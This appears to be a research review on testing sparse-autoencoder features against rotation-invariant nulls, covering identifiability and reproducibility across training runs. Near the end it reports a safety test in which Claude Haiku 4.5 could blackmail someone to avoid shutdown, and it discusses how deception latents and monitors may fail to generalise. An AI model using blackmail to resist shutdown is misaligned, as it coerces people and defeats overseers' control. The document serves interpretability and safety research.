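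Constant raw length does not guarantee constant whitened length, however. For example, a 768-dimensional layer with mean zero might have 50 strong components that hold 90 per cent of the variance. All tokens could have the same raw length, with half of them having 95 per cent of their squared length in those components and the other half 85 per cent. Whitening shrinks the strong components and magnifies the weak ones, so the two groups would have whitened squared lengths of about 412 and 1,124. The average excess kurtosis over random directions would then be 0.64. Researchers therefore need to measure the whitened lengths, because the architecture does not determine them.

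The residual stream is not normalised, and the lengths of its activations vary a lot. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this variation has little effect on the model, since RMSNorm removes it before any block reads the stream. When they swapped the directions of two random tokens' activations, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

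A sparse autoencoder usually takes the residual stream before normalisation as input, so a longer activation increases the input to every latent that points in roughly the same direction. Naihin and Stambler built an alternative encoder that multiplies the cosine between activation and latent by $\|x\|^a$, with $a$ learned. An ordinary encoder corresponds to $a = 1$. In Qwen3-8B, the learned exponent was about 0.26 when all latents shared one, and at most 0.5 when each had its own. At equal explained variance, the best single latent classified text correctly 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 per cent for the ordinary encoder, although the ordinary encoder did better on sentiment. Many of the ordinary encoder's latents mainly detected activation length. Its latents without a counterpart in the new dictionary were active 22 times as much on the longest quarter of activations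 as on the shortest.

The right null therefore depends on the claim. For an autoencoder trained on the raw stream, a spherical null that keeps the lengths is useful, because a dictionary trained on the surrogates can learn length detectors too. For a claim about what the next block reads, normalising the activations first makes more sense, and the surrogates then need constant raw length as well. One way to achieve this is to draw Gaussian vectors, rescale each to length $\sqrt{d}$, and adjust the Gaussian's mean and covariance until the rescaled vectors match the real ones.

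### A few tokens have massive activations

In many language models, a few activation coordinates take values in the thousands on a few tokens. Sun and colleagues found these *massive activations* almost entirely on the first token of a text and on delimiters such as full stops. In the seven models they checked, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The affected activations all point in nearly the same direction. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as implicit bias terms that are largely the same whatever the input.

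A simple model shows what they do to the null. Suppose the first token of every 128-token text has a large value $M$ along one direction, all other tokens have zero there, and the rest of each activation is spherical with constant length. If $p = 1/128$ is the share of first tokens, the excess kurtosis along that direction is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 \approx 123,$$

however large $M$ is. The average over random directions is close to zero. A test based on the most extreme direction would reject the null overwhelmingly, although nothing else in the layer is special.

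Massive activations always dominate the raw lengths, but their effect on the whitened lengths depends on how rare they are. In the example, the special direction adds 127 to the whitened squared length of a first token, compared with about 767 from the other directions. With texts of 2,048 tokens, it would add 2,047. The spherical null also spreads this variance over all tokens, so every artificial activation has a large component along a direction where most real activations have very little.

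Excluding the first token solves the problem in some models. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component before and after such exclusions.

| Share of variance on the first component (%) | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
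| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

For models like the last two, a filter on length may work better. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8 per cent of activations that were more than five times the median length, and the first component's share fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. In a late layer, a cut-off of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75 per cent, so the threshold needs checking in each layer. Whitening before training also helps, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered an autoencoder's error outside the first component by 39 per cent.

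These exclusions narrow the claim to ordinary tokens, but the excluded direction still matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced the first component with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. This direction is privileged both statistically and functionally, but that isn't evidence that thousands of others are.

The size of massive activations also depends on design choices that have little to do with what a model represents. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without a second RMSNorm at the output of each block. The extra RMSNorm cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. A test against an unfiltered spherical null could therefore give a much stronger rejection for one model than for another that is equally good.

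A separate problem is that large average activations can leave many latents permanently inactive. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that almost no latents died on GPT-2, but more than 70 per cent did on the protein model AlphaFold3 with the same settings. The ratio of the mean's size to the spread around it predicted how many latents would be inactive at the start of training. Surrogates with the real mean and covariance keep this ratio, so they should be about as hard to train on as the real activations. Noise centred on zero would be easier, making the comparison unfair.

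### Repeated tokens form clusters

Occurrences of a common word produce similar activations, so a layer's activations form clusters. These clusters break spherical symmetry even if different words have nothing in common.

Suppose a 768-dimensional layer represents 10,000 equally common tokens. Each token has an average activation in a random direction, and its occurrences scatter spherically around that average. The averages and the scatter each account for half of the variance. The excess kurtosis is about 14 along every token's average and close to zero along random directions. With one latent active, a dictionary with one direction per token explains half of the variance, while no dictionary of that size can explain more than about 2 per cent on spherical data. An autoencoder would beat the null easily, but its latents would only identify tokens, like the "Stark" latent that Heap and colleagues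 found in a random transformer.

Clusters are also an exception to the Diaconis–Freedman result that most random projections look alike. In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) prove a version that requires the variance not to be too concentrated in a few directions. Two well-separated clusters violate this condition, and a typical projection keeps them apart. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to each cluster separately. After whitening, random projections no longer reveal the clusters, because the two are within two standard deviations of each other along the line between them, but a search for low kurtosis would still find that line.

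The same remedy works for the null model. A *token-conditional* null keeps each token's average activation and randomises only the variation around it. The researcher subtracts each token's average from its activations, makes spherical surrogates of the remainders, and adds the averages back. The whitening step uses one covariance matrix pooled over all tokens, because few tokens occur often enough to estimate a separate matrix for each.

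If an autoencoder does better on real activations than on these surrogates, it has found structure beyond the identity of the current token. A latent that only detects "Stark" would do about as well on both. Rare tokens need care, because if a token occurs only once, its average is the activation itself, and the surrogate would copy it exactly. Pooling the covariance is also a simplification, so if activations scatter in different directions for different tokens, that difference will count as structure.

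A researcher could condition on clusters found by an algorithm instead of on tokens, which would also capture groups such as "text in French". But such a group may be a feature the autoencoder is supposed to find. As the number of clusters grows, the surrogates approach the real data, until no dictionary can score better on the real data than on the surrogates. The researcher should therefore fix the number of clusters in advance or report results for several numbers.

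### One-sided nonlinearities

A ReLU layer breaks rotational symmetry even when its input is pure noise. If the inputs to the neurons are independent standard Gaussians, each output is zero half the time and positive otherwise, with an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. The average excess kurtosis along a random direction in a layer of 768 such neurons is only 0.009.

The contrast is stronger in the gated layers that Llama and many other models use, where each neuron's activation is the product of two terms, only one of which passes through a smooth nonlinearity. If we replace that nonlinearity with ReLU for simplicity and let both terms start as independent Gaussians, the excess kurtosis along a neuron is 15, and none of it comes from features of the input.

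Researchers can address this by randomising before the nonlinearity. They can make spherical surrogates of the block's input, pass them through the block's own weights and nonlinearity, and compare the resulting neuron activations with the real ones. If the real activations are sparser, the extra sparsity must come from the distribution of the inputs. This test would be more informative about the neurons than a comparison with a random rotation, which mixes the effect of the nonlinearity with the effect of what the network has learned.

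### Real features can look almost spherical

Superposition causes the opposite error. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. Suppose all features have equal strength and each is active independently with probability $p = 1/160$. Each on–off variable then has an excess kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 6 \approx 155$, so the features themselves are very sparse.

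The projection onto a feature's direction also picks up every other feature that overlaps with it. If $c_i$ is the cosine with feature $i$, then $c_i^2$ averages $1/100$ and $c_i^4$ averages $3/(100 \times 102)$. Adding up the 3,199 other features gives

$$155 \times \frac{1 + \sum_i c_i^4}{\big(1 + \sum_i c_i^2\big)^2} \approx 155 \times \frac{1.94}{33^2} \approx 0.28.$$

The feature accounts for only 1/33 of the variance along its own direction, and the rest is a nearly Gaussian sum of many small contributions. Along a random direction, the same calculation without the feature's own contribution gives $155 \times 0.94/32^2 \approx 0.14$. Almost all of that comes from variation in the number of active features, which changes the length of the vector. Kurtosis therefore barely separates a true feature from a random direction, even though the data consist entirely of sparse features.

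In higher dimensions, a feature direction stands out more from a random one but is harder to find. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions and 50 active at a time, the excess kurtosis is about 0.50 along a feature and 0.06 along a random direction. A million samples would easily reveal the difference if we already knew the feature's direction. But in a million samples of pure Gaussian noise, a search can reach 0.59 by pointing at one sample, as calculated earlier, so a real feature would look less unusual than the best direction found in noise.

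Kurtosis misses the features here, although they can be found. On very similar data, the TopK autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues recovered nearly all of the features, while three other designs recovered almost none. A researcher who used kurtosis or one of those three designs might conclude that the activations had no preferred directions.

A failure to reject the null therefore means little until researchers have shown that the test can detect features when they exist. They can check this on synthetic data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, and its standard model has 16,384 random feature directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to score recovery. One is the average cosine between matched learned and true directions, and the other is how well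 each latent's activity predicts that of a true feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) takes its correlations from real text by treating the presence of each common word in a passage as a feature.

The researcher would run the whole test on many such data sets and count how often it rejects the null. If the test nearly always does, failing to reject the null on real activations is evidence that those activations lack features as common and as strong as the planted ones. The choice of statistic still matters, because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better recovery. In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered the accuracy of individual latents.

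### Circles and other curved features

Some features may not be directions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle $\theta$ on a circle, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in some plane, and all times are equally common. Rotating within that plane leaves the distribution unchanged. If a fraction $p$ of inputs involve a time of day and the coordinates are zero for the rest, the excess kurtosis is $1.5/p - 3$ in every direction within the plane. For $p = 0.01$ this is 147, far above the value for directions outside the plane.

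A test on the whole layer would correctly reject the spherical null, because the plane containing the circle is privileged. No direction within that plane is privileged, but an autoencoder still has to use some set of directions. With seven evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, it can explain 94 per cent of the variance on the circle, and it can do equally well after all seven are rotated by the same angle. It would therefore beat the null by a wide margin even though its directions are arbitrary.

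Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curved features of this kind, which they call *manifolds*, in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as a day, a year, a colour or a temperature, and plotted the activations along their leading principal components. The days formed a loop and the colours a curved surface. Smooth curves are weak evidence by themselves, since the sentences were chosen to vary along one concept. Their interventions are better evidence, because moving the activations gradually from one day or colour to the next also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

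They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same layer. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a few latents span the subspace that contains the curve, and the same latents are active all along it. At the other extreme, each latent responds to its own stretch of the curve. The trained autoencoders fell in between, with many partly redundant latents covering overlapping regions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of one latent accurately labeled as cold weather and another as extreme heat, though neither represents temperature as a whole.

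Curved features also undermine the test of agreement between runs. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well, so two training runs may find different latents for the same structure. Massive activations also cause disagreement, so disagreement alone does not prove that a feature is curved. Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span would be a fairer test. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which these subspaces largely recurred between runs, although individual latents often did not.

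A better null for this case randomises directions only within a chosen subspace. For the circle, a researcher would keep each activation's distance from the centre of the plane, replace its angle with a random one, and compare the two distributions. Finding that the real angles are evenly spread would rule out privileged directions within the plane, but not a privileged subspace. The days of the week would give a different result, because seven points on a circle have seven special angles. A histogram of the angles would reveal them, but kurtosis would not, because seven evenly spaced points have the same fourth moments in every direction as a full circle.

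To use this null, the researcher must first find the subspace, and should do so on separate data. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. This recovered the subspaces for temperature and colour, but the angles between decoder directions did not show which latents belonged together.

An autoencoder may also miss structure that its design is not suited to detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents each respond to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so they work best when such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK works best when concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents. In experiments summarised in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), ReLU and JumpReLU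 failed on clusters that no flat boundary could separate, and TopK reconstructed concepts poorly when their dimension exceeded its fixed number of active latents. Even if one design does no better on real activations than on surrogates, another might.

### Building artificial activations from latents

A researcher can build synthetic activations from an autoencoder's latents and test whether the network responds to them as it does to real activations, instead of comparing real activations with data that has no features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did this for an early layer of GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.

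They started from a real activation, moved it towards a target in 100 equal steps, and recorded how far the network's final activation shifted. The shift usually stays small at first and then jumps. They compared four kinds of target:

- another real activation;
- a draw from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations;
- a sum of latents, each about as common as one in the starting activation and equally strong;
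- a similar sum that also matches the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

The table gives the average step at which the final activation changed fastest. It also gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of those steps and the one for real targets. A value of zero means the distributions are identical.

| Target | Average step | Gap from real targets | Gap when steps are relative to distance |
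|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The network responded differently to Gaussian targets than to real ones, so matching the mean and covariance is not enough to produce realistic activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between latents matter too, because matching the angles brought the result much closer to the one for real targets. Part of this improvement comes from distance, since the angle-matched targets lay closer to the starting points. When each step covered one per cent of the distance to the target, the advantage of matching angles mostly disappeared, and a sum of randomly chosen latents came slightly closer to the real-target result, with a gap of 0.19.

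A second experiment moved each kind of activation in a random direction. Real activations could be moved farther than the others before the output changed. Even the angle-matched sums were no more robust than the Gaussian draws. Activations built from latents therefore still lack something that the network responds to.

The Gaussian in these experiments also lacks the varying lengths and token clusters of real activations, so the results don't show that preferred directions explain the difference. Running the same procedure on spherical and token-conditional surrogates would separate these explanations. The sums of latents cannot serve as a null for the autoencoder that supplied them, because constructing them assumes that its dictionary is right. They are more useful as positive controls, like the synthetic benchmarks.

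### Knockoffs

*Model-X knockoffs* are a statistical method for deciding which of many variables carry information about an outcome. It gives each variable an artificial copy with the same correlations with the other variables but no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables contain. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

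Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict the label from the latents and their copies together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of latent $j$ and its copy, the score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For an irrelevant latent, this score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents score above $t$. Enkhbayar chose the lowest $t$ at which this estimate, plus one, was at most 10 per cent of the number of latents scoring above $t$. This threshold selected 129 latents.

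The other 75 per cent are not necessarily noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. The null hypothesis is that a latent adds nothing to the prediction of sentiment once the other latents are known. A latent that reliably detects French text would fail this test but still be a good feature. The test is also unrelated to rotation. In the frozen-decoder experiments, latents with random decoder directions classified text almost as accurately as trained ones, so many of the random ones would probably pass too.

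The promised error rate is also uncertain, because it holds only if the copies are drawn from the correct distribution. Enkhbayar used Gaussian copies, but latents are never negative and many are zero on most inputs. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5 per cent of inputs.

The counting idea could still help test the claim about directions. A researcher could train one dictionary on real activations and another of the same size on surrogates, then measure the same statistic for every latent on fresh data. If 1,000 real latents and 50 surrogate latents exceeded some threshold, the null would account for roughly 5 per cent of the real ones. This estimate lacks the formal guarantee of knockoffs because the latents in the two dictionaries are not paired, but it does not need labelled text.

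## If the null is rejected, has a real feature been found?

Suppose a layer's whitened activations have 768 independent coordinates, one of them sparse and the other 767 standard Gaussian. With enough data, a test based on the most extreme direction will reject the spherical null. ICA will return 768 directions, but 767 of them are arbitrary, because rotating the Gaussian coordinates doesn't change their distribution. Rejecting the null shows only that some directions differ from others. To call a particular direction a feature of the network, a researcher also has to show that the data determine that direction and that the network uses it.

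### When does independence determine the directions?

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives the condition under which ICA has a unique answer. Suppose $x = As$, where $A$ is square and invertible and the sources in $s$ are independent and not constant. Then the distribution of $x$ determines the columns of $A$, up to their order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

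The proof uses a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich from the 1950s: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. After whitening, any other set of independent coordinates has the form $y = Qs$ for some rotation $Q$. If no source is Gaussian, no source can contribute to two of these coordinates, so $Q$ can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. The same is true if exactly one source is Gaussian. If that source contributed to two coordinates, it would be the only source they shared, so the two corresponding rows of $Q$ would have a nonzero inner product, which is impossible because the rows of a rotation are perpendicular.

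If two or more sources are Gaussian, the data determine the non-Gaussian directions, but any rotation of the Gaussian sources among themselves fits equally well. In the opening example, the data therefore determine the one sparse direction but not the other 767.

The directions of independent features can be unique even when there are more features than dimensions. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite an earlier result that if no source is Gaussian, the directions are unique as long as no two are parallel. They prove that with one Gaussian source, almost every choice of directions is still unique for up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources, which is 294,528 in GPT-2 Small. However, once the sources outnumber the dimensions, no linear map can recover their strengths. Forré proves that the directions remain unique under Gaussian noise with any covariance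 if they are linearly independent and no source has an independent Gaussian part.

Independence is the assumption that activations are most likely to break. Concepts such as "French text" and "Paris" tend to occur together, and variation in vector length makes all coordinates dependent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a weaker assumption, that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another, and finds that non-Gaussian sources no longer guarantee a unique answer. The spherical null is a counterexample to uniqueness. If we know one coordinate of a spherically symmetric vector, the expected value of every other coordinate is still zero by symmetry, so every rotation of the axes satisfies the weaker assumption, however heavy the tails.

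### When does sparsity determine the dictionary?

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume sparsity instead of independence. Each data point is $x = Wz$, where $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. They require different codes of this kind to produce different $x$, which means that any $2k$ columns of $W$ must be linearly independent. Given enough suitable samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every sample exactly, using codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries, must have the same columns as $W$ up to order and scale.

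Samples that use the same $k$ columns fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, and any alternative dictionary must have $k$ columns that span the same subspace. The individual columns lie where the subspaces for different sets of columns intersect.

Autoencoders trained on real activations do not meet at least two of these conditions. Reconstruction is never exact, and the theorem does not cover a dictionary that explains 85 per cent of the variance. The data also have to cover all combinations of columns. One version of the theorem assumes $k+1$ random samples from every set of $k$ columns, which for 64 active latents out of 16,384 is about $10^{182}$ samples. Fewer may be enough, but text will never produce most of those combinations.

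The condition on the columns is hard to check. It requires the *spark*, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, to exceed $2k$. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers often use the largest absolute cosine between two columns instead. The condition holds if that cosine is below $1/(2k-1)$. With 64 active latents the limit is 0.008, but among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. A dictionary of that size can't pass this check, but it may still meet the condition.

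*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries for which the sparse codes are unique. It also says that the encoder, which is nearly linear, may be too simple to find the right codes even when the dictionary is known.

### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

The theorems don't settle the matter for real activations, so researchers have tested it by retraining. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

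Autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents between runs, while those with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, responded to characters inside longer words.

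These shares are low if the goal is to find a unique list of features, but they are far above chance, which would rarely produce a cosine much above 0.15. The data therefore constrain a large part of the dictionary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reproducible each latent was across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted how many other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52 per cent of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. This matching criterion is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a match.

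The unstable directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were similar from run to run. To see whether crowding could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. The directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar low-dimensional subspaces. Hillar and Sommer's condition would lead us to expect this, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. A test could correctly reject the spherical null here even though the data don't single out those 20 directions.

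Stability also depends on the training objective. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity they explained 83 per cent of the variance, against 89 per cent for TopK. Their agreement doesn't prove that they found better features, since principal component analysis also returns the same directions every time, even on Gaussian data, as long as the variances differ. The fair baseline is still the agreement between autoencoders trained on surrogates.

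Gerasimov and colleagues did run a different control, on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its latents were stable, although their automated descriptions could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished trained from random networks where description scores might not. The low stability is a little surprising, because a random network still gives each token its own direction. Perhaps 16,384 latents can divide up GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens in too many equally good ways for many latents to be stable.

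### Does more data restore agreement?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared each of several autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion.

| Training activations | BatchTopK, shared (%) | ReLU, shared (%) |
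|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

More data increases agreement, which was still rising at 50 million activations, when reconstruction was already close to the reference. But the study doesn't show that autoencoders with different starting weights would converge. In two of its three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders had started from the same weights. If they did, part of the agreement comes from the shared start.

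Gerasimov and colleagues varied the starting weights and trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem helps explain why more data may not remove the instability. It proves that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow, but it assumes that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, even unlimited data will not determine which one training produces.

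### Can networks differ by a random rotation and still have special directions?

The comparisons so far have varied the autoencoder on a fixed network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared networks trained from different initial weights: nine copies of Pythia-70m and several copies of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia usually failed on another. Its average explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, where a negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean.

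McCann then ran the same text through both networks and found the rotation $R$ that brought the second network's activations as close as possible to the first's. After this one rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

The fitted rotations looked like uniformly random ones. For any rotation,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where the left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $R - I$. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so in Pythia's 512 dimensions the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of $R$ were also spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. These two checks are weaker than they sound, because shifting every coordinate along by one place would pass both. McCann ruled out such cases by showing that $R$ was about as far from the nearest reordering of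 coordinates as a random rotation would be.

It might seem to follow that no direction inside a network is special. But suppose that every network represents the same 512 sparse features along perpendicular axes, and that the random initial weights decide how the axes are oriented. Activations pooled from many networks would point equally in all directions, while within each network the feature axes would still be much sparser than random directions. All the activations of one network share a single rotation, which leaves their structure intact. Training is nearly symmetric under rotation, but each trained network has settled on one orientation. (Adam favours the coordinate axes somewhat, but a few unusual coordinates out of 512 would hardly affect these statistics.)

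The successful transfer also does not show that special directions exist. If $R$ maps one network's activations close to the other's, token by token, then any dictionary that works on the first set, even a random one, will work on the second. McCann tested an autoencoder trained on real activations from the bracket-tracking model. It explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance, and about 98 to 99 per cent for a sibling network's activations after rotation. The noise has no special directions beyond its differences in variance, so in this model nearly all of the score depends on the covariance. McCann ran the noise control only on this small model, and the result could differ for Pythia.

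Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different copies of Pythia matched with an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. McCann concludes that the decoders agree and only the encoders read from a rotated frame. But if the activations are rotated, a decoder that has learned their directions must be rotated too, and the best matches should have cosines of about 0.15. More likely, the autoencoders started from the same random decoder and changed it little, so the high cosines would reflect that starting point rather than features the networks share.

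### Features of the data or features of the network?

Even a direction that recurs in every run may reflect the text more than the network. Heimersheim gives a hypothetical example in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, in which a language model is trained without Wikipedia, and an autoencoder is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder will probably find latents for Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style because they help compress the activations, even though nothing in the language model's training would have led it to set aside directions for either.

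In the other example, an autoencoder trained on a model's activations while it plays strategy games finds a latent for strategic deception. The model has no feature for strategic deception, and its deception in these games comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. The latent detects deception in the games because all of it looks similar. Outside the games, the power-dynamics feature could produce deception that the latent misses.

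A rotation-invariant null cannot detect either problem, because the Wikipedia and deception latents would both reflect real structure in the activations. Heimersheim instead proposes testing whether someone could use the network's weights, without the data set, to tell five latents from five made-up directions with similar properties. This is possible in toy models of superposition, because the weights visibly line up with the features.

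The more common tests are *ablation*, which removes a latent's contribution to the activation, and *steering*, which adds to that contribution or scales it. In both, the researcher watches the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues ablated random sets of latents and found that stable ones mattered much more than unstable ones for predicting the next token. The difference remained when they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. But the stable latents also included more with large activations, so removing them may simply have disturbed the network more.

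Steering can show that a direction has an effect, but not that it is exactly the direction the network uses. If we add a small vector $\varepsilon v$ to an activation, an output changes by about $\varepsilon\, g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. Suppose the output depends only on the activation's component along a direction $f$. Then $g$ is parallel to $f$, and steering along any direction with a cosine of 0.7 to $f$ produces about 70 per cent of the full effect. This may partly explain why autoencoders with partly frozen decoders edited facts as well as fully trained ones. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically produce about 4 per cent of the full effect, so a direction can easily beat random ones without being close to $f$.

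Steering is better at separating latents that look alike. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model at Anthropic for the colour of grass and looked at two active latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both responded to text about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing. But when they asked for the hex code of green, inhibiting that second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A network can therefore use a latent on some prompts even if inhibiting it has no effect on another.

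The researchers could see this difference in the later latents that each one feeds. They collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group's latents and scored the position of the right one from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average position |
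|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later latents it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the two usual kinds of description, Opus did little better than guessing. This shows that a latent can have a clear and accurate description that includes very little about what the latent does in the network. Goel and colleagues chose the groups to be confusing, so the table doesn't measure how often descriptions mislead in general.

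The distinction matters for safety audits. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, several latents were related to desperation. Only one fed later latents that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

### Is it enough for a dictionary to be useful?

All of this assumes that a latent should correspond to something in the network, but many uses don't require that. JPEG compresses photographs with cosine patterns, and its usefulness doesn't depend on photographs being made of cosines. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard autoencoder latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Heimersheim also describes this position and accepts that someone who holds it need not expect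 latents to match the model's own features.

Two dictionaries can perform similarly with largely different latents. The BatchTopK autoencoder that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million activations shared only 2 per cent of its latents with the reference, but its best single latent for a given concept classified text about as well as the reference's, and its reconstructions were nearly as good. Failure to agree is therefore no objection if someone only needs a dictionary for these tasks.

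On this view, a dictionary should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives a researcher could use for the same task, such as the raw activations, principal components or a random dictionary, and not by comparison with a spherical null. Learned latents have outperformed such alternatives on some tasks, such as matching theorems across proof assistants, but not on others.

However, a feature that is useful on one task may not be useful on another. A deception monitor that works on held-out examples from two strategy games has proved useful for those games. To expect it to work in a company's email system, we need some reason to think the network uses the same mechanism there, which brings back the question of what the network uses.

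A dictionary can also be useful without being complete. Paulo and Belrose write that interest in autoencoders came partly from the hope that listing all of a model's features would let researchers verify statements such as "a model will never lie". Such a check fails if the list omits even one relevant feature. Their nine runs on Pythia suggest that a single dictionary omits many, since each run found interpretable latents that the other eight had missed.
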